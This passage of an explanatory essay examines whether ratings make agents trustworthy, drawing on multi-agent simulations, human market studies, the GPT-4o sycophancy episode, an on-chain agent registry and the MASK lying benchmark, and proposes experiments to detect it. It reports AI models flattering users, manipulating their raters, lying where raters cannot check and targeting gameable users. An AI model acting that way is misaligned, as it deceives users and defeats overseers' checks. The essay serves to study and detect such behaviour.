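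The second game, Harvest, is closer to a real shared resource. Ten agents move around a grid collecting apples. Apples regrow at a rate that depends on how many remain nearby, and an area that agents have stripped bare never recovers. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for a while. They judge one another by fixed rules:

- Taking one of the last two apples in the observer's view earns a negative opinion.
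- Standing next to such an apple and leaving it alone earns a positive one.
- If an observer can see no apples at all, everyone in its view gets a negative opinion.
- Firing at an agent whose reputation isn't negative earns a negative opinion.

Without reputation, agents stripped the grid and ended up with about 50 apples each, compared with more than 110 with reputation. This is stronger evidence of real improvement than a rise in reputation would be, because the apple count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

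When agents shared opinions with the whole group, the harvest was largest but less equally divided. Wu and Silva suggest this is because agents with a bad reputation could not escape it, so others repeatedly removed them from the game. Bad reputations were not always deserved, since under the third rule an agent that has taken nothing gets a negative opinion for walking through an area that others have stripped. Sharing opinions locally kept most of the gain in apples without the loss of equality.

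### Whether agents could manipulate the ratings

In most of these experiments, an agent had few ways to improve its rating except by behaving better. GPT-4o's buyers discovered the real quality of every product and were instructed to rate honestly. A seller could escape bad ratings only by taking a new identity, which registries for real AI agents may or may not prevent. In the complaint study, a formula generated the complaints, so sellers couldn't talk a customer out of complaining or invent complaints about a rival. The central judge in the prisoner's dilemma followed a fixed rule with an error rate of one in a thousand. Where reputation produced cooperation in these settings, the ratings mostly tracked behaviour.

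Wu and Silva's agents couldn't lie about one another either, because fixed rules determined their opinions and the simulation passed these on truthfully. The researchers leave false reports about competitors to future work. The agents could still have exploited the rules in Harvest. Opinions depend only on what others see, so an agent might show restraint when others are watching and take the last apples when alone. An agent could also build a good reputation by loitering beside a scarce apple, since each step at full reputation is worth as much as eating one. The large harvests show that loitering didn't become the norm, but they don't rule out either tactic.

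In one version of their experiment, Anastassacos and colleagues let a randomly chosen third agent label both players after each encounter. It could choose any label and earned nothing for judging well. Without extra support, the agents defected and the labels carried no useful information. Replacing half the group with fixed agents raised cooperation among the learners to only 30%. When the learners were also rewarded for how well they would do against themselves, cooperation reached 80%. In most of these successful runs, they had learned to label cooperators good and defectors bad, but this took far more support than when a central judge assigned the labels.

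An agent that can benefit from the ratings it gives may use them to influence others. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which one agent decides how much to give another, and the recipient then publishes a score for the giver. The learning agent's reward was what it received minus what it gave, with no bonus for reputation. It used the public record to model how each of the other agents gives and scores. With these models, it calculated how changing its own gifts or scores would affect everyone's reputation and, through them, what it later received.

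In the main test, one of the other agents never gave anything, and another gave more when its own score and its partner's were both high. The learner did best by giving enough to protect its own score and inflating the second agent's score, which made that agent give more. It reached 99% of the payoff available under full cooperation. Standard learning methods, including one that scaled an agent's reward by its reputation, settled on giving almost nothing.

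In this outcome the agents cooperated, but the learner also manipulated the record. It chose its scores to influence the other agent, so a third party relying on them would learn what the learner wanted, which might differ from how the other agent had behaved. In this case the score encouraged generosity. But when each pair met only once in each role, the learner had less to gain from its scores and gave everyone the same one, and its payoff fell to 79% of the full-cooperation level.

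Lin and colleagues also tested the method in a prisoner's dilemma against two agents that followed stern judging. The learner sometimes defected against partners in good standing to get the game's highest payoff. The other agents followed fixed rules and never learned to distrust it, so these results show how one strategic agent can exploit an existing reputation system, but not what would happen if every agent were strategic.

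## Ratings in the field: sellers, public services and deployed AI

Researchers can look up what every seller did in a simulated market. In a real market, they need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the raters, and often nobody has collected one. Field studies have still found both improvement and manipulation, mostly among people and firms. There is less evidence on deployed AI, and much of it comes from the companies concerned.

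### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by Jin and Leslie, tests whether publishing a rating makes firms better, using restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County. In January 1998, two months after a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, the county began issuing each restaurant a card with the grade from its latest hygiene inspection. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Some cities required restaurants to display the card, while others left the choice to the owner, at least at first.

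The county had inspected restaurants for years, so Jin and Leslie could compare scores before and after it introduced the cards. Average scores rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 at the end of 1998, but most of the rise came from changes to the scoring criteria. In July 1997 the county dropped the inspector's overall impression from the score, which added 8.1 points. Another change in March 1998 added 2.3. The researchers attributed 4.4 points to compulsory display of the cards and 3.3 to voluntary display.

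Hygiene grade cards gave restaurants a financial reason to want a good grade. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

The inspectors seem to have changed their behavior too. Before the cards, scores formed a smooth curve. Afterwards there was a large spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie thought it more likely that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short than that restaurants cleaned up just enough to reach 90. An inspector may do this without any persuasion, because they feel bad about giving a B that will lose the owner customers. Attaching money to a rating can therefore distort it even if the people being rated do nothing to influence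 it.

Jin and Leslie tested whether kitchens had become cleaner with a measure that no inspector controlled, hospital admissions for digestive illnesses that usually come from food. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and these illnesses with other digestive disorders, which grade cards should not affect. Compulsory display of the cards appeared to reduce food-related admissions by 20%. Some of this fall could have come from customers moving to cleaner restaurants, but they estimated that movement from the revenue data and concluded that it did not explain the whole fall.

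This result became one of the most cited successes of public ratings. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials and commentators had mentioned it in 61% of the debates they identified about introducing restaurant grades elsewhere. But it did not hold up when they extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and added the illnesses that California doctors and laboratories must report by law. The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history struck Southern California shortly before the cards appeared. A single egg ranch seems to have been the main source. Salmonella accounted for 61% of the food-related admissions in the original data, and the outbreak was fading just as grading began.

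Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak and no restaurant grades. The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people:

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grading starts in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grade cards in 1998, although none had changed its grading policy. The estimated effect was still a fall of about a quarter in food-related admissions, close to the estimate for Los Angeles.

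In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that the decline in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and northern California but not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles cards might also have improved restaurants in nearby counties. That is possible, but the outbreak explains the pattern more easily, because cases in Orange County fell by 41% in 1998, twice the fall in Los Angeles, and both declines began before anyone saw a card.

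The correction doesn't show that the cards failed. An earlier version of the critique by Ho and colleagues noted that a few outbreaks cause most of these hospital admissions, so better designs cannot detect even a substantial effect. Admissions were independent of the inspectors, as a ground-truth measure should be, but they were also affected by contaminated eggs. The critics did not re-examine the inspection scores or the revenue figures. There is still good evidence that restaurants wanted higher grades and got them, but only weak evidence about how much cleaner their kitchens became.

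Later grading schemes had similar problems with raters. *Fudging the Nudge* examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, focusing on San Diego and New York. The Transparency Policy Project, which reviews disclosure schemes, reports that research by Daniel Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring among New York's inspectors.

### Removing a threat on eBay

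Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other after a sale, and sellers could discourage negative ratings by giving one in return. In January 2008 eBay wrote that sellers retaliated eight times as often as buyers did. From that May, it allowed sellers to give buyers only positive ratings.

*Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) studied what sellers did once they had lost this threat. A year before the May 2008 change, eBay had added a second set of ratings, in which buyers gave one to five stars for the item's description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. Sellers saw only averages, so they could not identify and punish a critical buyer. The change did not alter these anonymous ratings, so the researchers could use them to measure its effect. They followed about 15,000 eBay users, but only about a third had enough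 anonymous ratings for the main analysis.

The average anonymous rating rose from 4.71 to 4.76. Because nearly all sellers scored between 4.3 and 4.9, this increase was enough to lift a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Ratings rose by 0.09 for sellers who had been below average and by 0.03 for the rest. Sellers did not leave the site any faster than before.

The researchers also read 470 complaints that buyers had left before the change. Poor communication appeared in 43% of them and an item that never arrived in 38%. Most of these faults are easy to fix, but many sellers had found it easier to rely on the threat of retaliation. Once eBay removed that threat, they apparently started answering messages and sending the items.

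This study's weakness is that its outcome is another rating. If buyers' standards had relaxed in summer 2008, the scores would have risen without any improvement in service. Klein and colleagues checked that the number of anonymous ratings per seller stayed about the same, and eBay printed a description beside each star to keep standards steady. The rise also began straight after the change, with no upward trend before it. This evidence makes better service the most likely explanation, but nobody compared the stars with delivery records.

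A second study of the same change, Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan's *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, attributed 49% to 77% of the gain in the marketplace's quality to poor sellers leaving or losing market share, and the rest to sellers improving their service. The two studies may disagree partly because Klein and colleagues followed changes in individual sellers, while Hui and colleagues measured the marketplace as a whole, where quality also rises if buyers move to better sellers. But Klein and colleagues also looked for a drop in poor sellers' activity and found none, so the difference in method doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

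Buyers gain either way, but the source of the gain matters in judging whether ratings make agents trustworthy. If most of the gain came from poor sellers losing business, the ratings mainly picked out sellers who were already good.

Better behaviour on eBay may also end when a seller no longer needs a good name. Klein and colleagues cite a study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu (2010), which found that sellers received more negative feedback just before they left the site than over their whole careers. This is consistent with conditional honesty, but the bad ratings could also have led the sellers to leave. A seller whose supplier fails might ship late, collect bad ratings and give up, without ever having planned to cheat. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need more than the ratings. They would need to know when the seller decided to leave, or to follow sellers who had to leave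 on a date they did not choose.

### Surgeons who choose their patients

Phillip Leslie, a researcher on the restaurant study, doubted that its lesson would apply to medicine. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), he warned that health plans might change what they do to get the best grade even if the grading criteria were poor.

Something similar had already happened in heart surgery. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of bypass patients by hospital and by surgeon. A surgeon can lower this rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 patients need surgery, and that 80 have a 2% chance of dying in the operation and 20 have a 10% chance. A surgeon who operates on everyone loses 3.6 patients on average, a death rate of 3.6%. One who refuses the 20 riskiest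 patients has an average published rate of 2%. But if those 20 have a 20% chance of dying without surgery, average deaths among all 100 patients rise from 3.6 to 5.6.

Doctors could still benefit from refusing sick patients even though the states adjusted their figures for each patient's condition, because doctors can see risks that the records leave out.

In *Is More Information Better?*, David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite (2003) observed this selection by studying elderly Americans who had suffered a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack, so the health of the whole group can't improve just because surgeons have become more selective. The researchers also compared the two states with others that published no report cards.

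After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the report cards, their bypass patients were healthier before surgery than earlier patients had been, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Spending on heart-attack patients rose, and outcomes worsened for the sicker ones. Ho and colleagues summarise the study as concluding that the report cards had made society worse off. Its data cover only the first few years, and the researchers acknowledged that benefits might appear once hospitals had time to improve.

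Each published death rate could be correct for the patients who had surgery, while the harm fell on patients who were not counted. A booking assistant could cause similar uncounted harm by discouraging travellers whose requests were likely to fail, as the filtered assistant did in the training experiments.

### Hotels and bought reviews

Good reviews bring in money, which gives sellers a reason to fake them. Klein and colleagues cite a finding that an extra half star on the review site Yelp made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often.

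Researchers can't count fake reviews directly because a good fake looks like a real review. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, instead compared the same hotel's reviews on Expedia and TripAdvisor. Only customers who had booked through Expedia could review a hotel there, while anyone could post on TripAdvisor. Faking a review was therefore much cheaper on TripAdvisor, but the hotel's real quality was the same on both sites.

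The two sites might still attract different kinds of traveller, so the researchers also compared hotels that had more or less to gain from faking reviews. They argued that an independent hotel whose owner has no other hotels gains most, and that a branded chain hotel whose owner has several gains least, partly because a scandal would hurt the owner's other hotels.

An example with invented figures shows how the two comparisons combine. Suppose 38% of a chain hotel's reviews on Expedia have five stars, compared with 40% on TripAdvisor. For an independent hotel, the shares are 40% and 46%. The chain's two-point gap is a rough measure of how much more generous TripAdvisor's users are. Subtracting it from the independent hotel's six-point gap leaves four points, which would be the estimate of extra faking.

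Independent hotels had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia, which could reflect fake reviews or just a taste for small hotels among TripAdvisor's users. Mayzlin and colleagues also found that hotels whose neighbours had a strong incentive to fake reviews had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia. Sabotage by competitors could explain these low ratings, but a taste for small hotels can't easily explain why travellers would dislike the hotel next door to one.

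The method measures differences in faking between hotels and between sites, not the total amount. If chain hotels also faked reviews, or if owners booked rooms through Expedia to review their own hotels, the estimate would be too low. The method also can't identify individual reviews as fake.

Restricting reviews to customers does not fully solve the problem either, because sellers can pay customers for good reviews. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio watched Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited people to buy a product, give it five stars and get their money back. They therefore knew which products sellers had bought reviews for, and when, without having to guess from the text of the reviews.

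Products' average ratings and sales rose while sellers were buying reviews. When the sellers stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for newer products. The researchers concluded that most of the products with fake reviews were low quality. This pattern is evidence against the more charitable explanation that sellers of good products buy a few reviews to get noticed and then live up to them. However, some of the later one-star reviews may come from buyers who were more annoyed by a mediocre product because they had expected an excellent one.

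### The GPT-4o update

Unlike these sellers and surgeons, an AI model can learn from ratings through training. The best-documented case of a deployed model that may have done so is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users found that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI said it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

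OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company combines several reward signals when it trains a model, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

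A short calculation shows how adding a signal can reverse what training favours. Suppose a user proposes a bad business plan. Compared with a frank reply, an enthusiastic one scores 0.3 lower on the main signal but is 20 percentage points more likely to get a thumbs-up. If the thumbs-up signal has weight w, training favours enthusiasm when

0.2w > 0.3

which means when w is above 1.5. At a weight of 1 the model learns to be frank, and at a weight of 2 it learns to flatter, although the users and their ratings are the same in both cases. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights.

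The update that added the thumbs-up signal also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and trained it on newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The posts report no comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs-up signal, so the claim that user feedback contributed is the judgement of people who knew the system well, not an experimental result.

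OpenAI had tested the update before release. It did well on offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests behind the release decision measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against good test results. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

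The trial with users could not have caught the problem, because it measured whether people liked the model, and the new reward had trained the model to be liked. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the version OpenAI released had won its trial partly because users were more likely to come back to it every day. Flattery can raise return visits as well as thumbs-ups.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the figures looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and offer an optional trial period for some releases. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it uses feedback and was trying to measure whether ChatGPT is useful over the long term, not only whether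 people liked an answer at the time. It did not say it had stopped training on user feedback.

The documentation for GPT-5, released the same month, describes a more direct remedy. OpenAI scored replies in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used that score as a reward in training. On its own offline test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

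These are large improvements, but as with the earlier penalties for agreement and misconduct, the model may still flatter users in ways that the grader does not detect. An independent measure would track what happened to users afterwards, such as whether people with bad business plans went ahead and lost money. OpenAI's published figures do not cover that.

### A public registry for AI agents

Other AI systems now have public ratings, as eBay sellers do. ERC-8004, the standard that gives AI agents a persistent identity on a blockchain, went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and soon afterwards on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. Agents can check each other's ratings there before paying for a service. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the registrations and ratings up to 13 May 2026, about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings.

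Most of the registered agents do not seem to do anything. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid description and listed at least one service.

Anyone can rate an agent without having dealt with it. The registry rejects ratings from the agent's own owner or operator, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. Raters also choose their own scale. Some score out of five, others out of 100, and more than 700 ratings on Base record an agent's revenue. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, which mixes all of these together unless the person requesting it selects one type of rating.

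The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, so one extreme value can move an average anywhere. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

Xiong and colleagues also considered a safer version that ignores anything above 100. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of perfect ratings needed to lift it to a threshold τ is

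n(τ − m)/(100 − τ), rounded up

The researchers counted an agent as trusted if its ratings averaged at least 90. An agent with four ratings averaging 88 needs only one more rating of 100, which raises its average to 90.4. An agent with 100 ratings and the same average needs 20 more ratings of 100. Most agents have very few ratings, and the typical agent on each blockchain needed only one rating of 100 to reach the threshold. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed no more than five.

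The only cost is the blockchain's transaction fee. The table gives the main results:

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cost of lifting an agent to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
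| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On Base, the typical agent whose payments the researchers could trace had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of the manipulation. The fee therefore offers little protection, but the profit from cheating can't be calculated because nobody knows how much extra business a higher score would bring.

The costs also apply only if people rely on an average of everyone's ratings. The standard warns against this. Users are expected to choose which reviewers to count, or to rely on outside services that calculate their own scores. At least one such service ignores the raw average. Xiong and colleagues reply that the wider system for judging reviewers does not yet exist, and outside services still have to work from ratings that anyone can fake.

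### Cheap manipulation and learned manipulation

A low price shows that manipulation is possible and probably tempting. To find out whether it was happening, Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. The largest groups gave long lists of agents the same scores with the same labels. One reviewer on Base had rated a single agent 1,181 times. The researchers concluded that this activity looked more like automated seeding of reputations than independent reviews.

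Shared funding is good evidence that the same people control several accounts, but weaker evidence of their motives. A company that ran honest safety checks from many accounts, all funded from its main one, would also be flagged. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum, as self-promotion would, but lowered it by 9 points on BSC and made almost no difference on Base. The flagged ratings on BSC could be attacks on competitors, or the output of a program that gives every agent about the same mark.

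Nothing in this record shows that an AI agent learned to manipulate its rating. The registry lists accounts, which a person, a simple script or an AI agent can operate. An owner who buys praise for an agent is doing what the Amazon sellers did, and the agent's own behaviour need not change. To show learning, researchers would have to follow an agent whose reward depended on its rating and observe it starting to influence the raters, as the simulated booking assistant did. The GPT-4o update comes closer, because OpenAI put users' ratings into the reward and the model's behaviour then changed. But several causes were mixed together in that case, and although the model learned to please people who could rate it, there is no sign that it set out to raise a score.

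The registry also cannot show which agents deserve their ratings. Removing the flagged ratings does not make the average reliable, because almost none of the remaining ratings come with proof of a transaction either. If an agent's score rises from 80 to 95, the agent may be serving customers better, its owner may have spent half a cent to inflate the score, or an outside service may have started rating the agent on a different scale.

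Researchers of human markets overcame this difficulty only by finding evidence outside the rating, such as data on the patients surgeons did not operate on. ERC-8004 includes a plan for collecting such evidence in a separate registry, where independent checkers would repeat an agent's work and record whether it was correct. Xiong and colleagues found no working version of this registry on any of the three blockchains.

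## Experiments that tell trustworthy agents from rating manipulators

Observers of a public registry can see that an agent's score has risen, but not why. Experimenters can find out more, because they control what raters see, what a good rating is worth and which cases the agent faces. The table lists seven experiments, with the result to expect from each if the agent has become trustworthy and if it has learned to manipulate its ratings.

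| Experiment | Robust trustworthiness | Conditional honesty | Rating manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track rating and ground truth through training | Both improve | Both improve | Rating rises while ground truth stalls or falls |
| Train on accurate, noisy and influenceable ratings | Honest with all three | Honest with accurate or noisy ratings | Dishonest with influenceable ratings |
| Move the raters' blind spot | Honest everywhere | Lies appear where checks have stopped | Lies stay in the old blind spot or move to the new one |
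| Remove the stake | Honesty unchanged | Honesty falls if lying still brings some gain | Lies told for the rating stop, unless they have become a habit |
| Pair cases that raters can and can't check | No gap in honesty | Honest only where raters can check | Dishonest where raters can't check, with higher ratings as a result |
| Examine vulnerable users separately | Equally honest with everyone | Less honest with users who can't catch lies | Misleads gameable users and treats others well |
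| Compare statements with beliefs | They match, even under pressure | They match unless lying pays | They conflict when lying pays, or the statements are true but misleading |

Conditional honesty turns into manipulation wherever lying pays, so the last two columns often describe the same agent in different circumstances.

### Following the rating and the truth

To track how trust ratings and a ground-truth measure change during training, a developer saves copies of the agent at regular intervals and tests each copy on the same cases, none of which appear in training. New raters judge the answers without knowing which copy wrote them, and the developer checks the same answers against the ground-truth measure.

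Wen and colleagues compared copies of a model from before and after training. Testing copies saved during training would also show when ratings and accuracy diverge. If training first improves both and later improves only the ratings, comparing just the first and last copies combines the useful part of training with the harmful part.

Williams and colleagues tested the copy that had earned the highest reward, because a developer would normally release that one. If the last gains in reward come from manipulation, that copy may also be one of the most manipulative. A developer could use the passenger list to pick a better copy, but would then need new cases to judge it, because the list would no longer be an independent measure of that copy.

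The main confound is that the agent may have had no honest way to improve, like the reading model that couldn't see most of the passage. The developer can check this by training another copy directly on the ground truth. If that copy doesn't improve either, the experiment shows only what the agent does when honest work can't raise its rating.

### Changing why the ratings are wrong

If the rating and the truth do part ways, the developer can look for the cause by training matched agents. They share a starting model, a set of requests and a training method, but receive different ratings:

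- Accurate: travellers rate the assistant after the airline has told them the result.
- Noisy: travellers know the result, but a program flips some of their ratings at random.
- Influenceable: travellers see only the assistant's reply.

If only the agent that can influence its raters becomes dishonest, the cause is that influence rather than inaccurate ratings in general. The other two agents may still be honest only under certain conditions, so the developer also has to test them in situations where lying is rewarded.

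Liang and colleagues compared immediate and hindsight ratings, which resemble two of these arms. Adding the noisy arm would show whether errors the agent can't influence do the same damage.

Random errors also slow learning, which confounds the comparison. At the 22% error rate of the earlier booking example, the agent needs roughly three times as many ratings to learn as much as it would without errors. The developer should give the arm with random errors more data, or compare agents that have made similar progress.

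The error rates also match only at the start. If the assistant that can influence its ratings learns to lie about every failure, the share of its ratings that are wrong rises from 22% to 26%.

### Moving the blind spot

Suppose that during training, travellers learn the true result of a hotel booking before they rate the assistant, but not the result of a refund request. After training, the company swaps the two, so that travellers learn the result of a refund request before rating but not that of a booking. It explains the change to the assistant in its instructions and tests the assistant without further training.

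A robustly trustworthy assistant admits both refund and hotel failures throughout. If an assistant switches from lying about refunds to lying about hotels, its honesty depends on what travellers can check. If it keeps lying about refunds and admitting hotel failures, it has learned a habit tied to the subject. Training on honest replies about refunds may correct that habit, but an assistant that adapts to the checks may lie about something else.

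Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, draw a similar distinction between a learned response and an attempt to change what someone believes. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a learned response. They recommend testing models in the same way, by changing the situation slightly and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

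An assistant that behaves the same after the swap may not have understood the new instructions. The company can check by asking it, in a separate conversation, which results travellers will receive. Refund failures may also be harder to explain than hotel failures, so the company should train a second group of assistants with hotels hidden and refunds visible.

### Removing the stake

An experimenter can test whether an agent's honesty depends on its rating by announcing that a round is unrated, telling the agent that no further business will follow, or keeping its reputation high whatever it does. Yang and colleagues fixed reputation at a high level in their free-lying arm, where false claims could still attract buyers.

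An unrated round removes the penalty for a lie, but also the thumbs-up that the lie might have earned. Even an assistant that is honest only to protect its ratings then has no reason to lie. To expose such an assistant, the company needs to leave another reason to lie, such as a commission on every booking that the assistant reports as confirmed.

The company can tell the assistant that ratings no longer count, which tests whether its behaviour depends on what it is told about the stakes. Or it can continue training with a reward for lying and no penalty, which tests how long the assistant stays honest. The second test is very demanding, because almost any model will change if training rewards lying for long enough. Switching off the ratings without telling the assistant would show very little, because a trained model behaves the same way until further training changes it.

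The wording of the announcement is a confound. Yang and colleagues report that when their note to sellers spelled out a rule about honesty, sellers became honest even in the free-lying arm. An experiment that uses such a note measures obedience to a reminder. Announcements should therefore not mention honesty, and a comparison group should receive an equally long note about something irrelevant.

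### Cases that differ only in what raters can check

For a more direct test, the company can write two versions of each failed booking. In the visible version, the assistant's instructions say that the airline will email the traveller before the rating. In the hidden version, they say that the email will arrive a week after the rating. The versions are otherwise identical, and the assistant handles them in separate conversations. The comparison of the same hotel's reviews on Expedia and TripAdvisor was based on similar reasoning, but the company can match its own pairs much more closely.

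A gap shows that the assistant's honesty depends on the check, but not how it came to depend on it. If the starting model showed no gap and hidden failures now earn high ratings, training has probably taught the assistant to manipulate ratings. If travellers could check every result during training, the assistant could not gain from lying, so a gap in the first hidden cases suggests conditional honesty.

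A helpful assistant may also give fewer details about a failure if the airline is about to email them to the traveller. This could lower the disclosure rate in visible cases and hide part of a real gap. The company should therefore score only whether the reply makes clear that the traveller has no seat.

### Looking for vulnerable users

An average over all travellers can hide serious harm to a few. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, for example, the assistant targeted the 2% of users who were gameable. To look for such targeting, the researchers gave the model two versions of the same user, one with traits of gameable users and one without, and compared its written reasoning about each. A developer can compare an agent's honesty toward each version in the same way.

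The developer can write such pairs only if it knows which trait matters. If it doesn't, it can run a separate survey that shows users replies with known errors and records which users approve of them. It can then compare how the assistant treats those users and everyone else, without having to guess which trait, such as age, wording or favourite colour, the assistant may use to recognise them.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. A user's messages and saved history give it much more information. Tests with annotators may therefore miss harm that appears with users.

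An agent can treat users differently without manipulating them. It might explain a failed booking more gently to a nervous traveller, for example, as long as the explanation is true. Comparing many groups also makes false alarms likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so any suspicious difference needs a second test on new conversations.

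### What a model says and what it believes

When an assistant falsely confirms a booking, it may be lying or it may have misread the error. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, developed a test that separates the two by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. MASK contains 1,500 examples, each about a fact that researchers can check, and works in three steps:

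1. The model receives a task, such as writing a press statement, that gives it a reason to say something false.
2. In separate conversations, the researchers ask neutrally about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims.

If the neutral answers agree, MASK treats them as the model's belief. A statement made under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts counts as an inaccuracy. A model can therefore be honest but mistaken. Evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs don't count as lies.

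The published lying rates for ten leading models of early 2025 ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across a larger group, models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more, so a test of factual accuracy can't replace a test of honesty.

MASK's honesty score is 100% minus the lying rate, so a model can score well by being evasive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 73%, but no model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. At least 27 points of its score therefore came from evasions or unclear beliefs.

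A booking company could use the same method. After the assistant replies to a traveller, the company shows the booking tool's record to a fresh copy of the model and asks whether the booking succeeded. Suppose the booking failed but the assistant told the traveller it had succeeded. If the copy says it failed, the assistant probably had the information and misreported it. If the copy also says it succeeded, the model probably misread the record. To detect conditional honesty, the company would need to run the test both when the traveller could find out about the failure and when they couldn't.

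Smith and colleagues describe two ways MASK's comparison can go wrong. The first is role-play. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied as if writing a story, describing its own posture and expression. MASK would label this reply a lie, though the model may have treated the scene as fiction. When the researchers asked several Google models how plausible such instructions were, most rated them much less plausible than instructions written by real users.

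The second problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. So a model that contradicts itself across two conversations may have changed its belief rather than lied.

Some cases are also hard to classify. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* lists six kinds of pressure in MASK, including requests to continue a draft that contains a falsehood. In this category, an automated detector described in *Just Ask Jev* (2026) labeled 13 answers deceptive that MASK's own judge did not. In 11 of them, the model had continued the user's false draft, and MASK's judge had classified the model as making no commitment of its own.

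A MASK score also doesn't predict every kind of dishonesty. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no significant correlation between models' lying rates on MASK and another measure of dishonesty. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the honesty scores of 12 models with their success at playing an imposter in a game. Two models with similar honesty scores, 55 and 58, won 37% and 67% of their games. Both comparisons involve few models, and skill at a game isn't the same as a tendency to lie.

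MASK is designed not to measure deception by omission, so an assistant that answers a traveller's question about a failed booking with true remarks about bad weather could pass. Abdulhai and colleagues' measure could detect this kind of deception because it compares a listener's beliefs with the truth.

### A worked example

Several of these experiments fit into one protocol for the booking assistant. All its results here are invented.

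1. The company builds a test version of the booking tool that fails on 20 of every 100 requests. Some failures disappear if the assistant corrects the request and tries again, so it can earn better ratings honestly.
2. It writes 700 failed bookings that no retry can fix, each in a visible and a hidden version, and keeps them out of training.
3. It trains four assistants on accurate ratings, four on noisy ratings and four on influenceable ratings.
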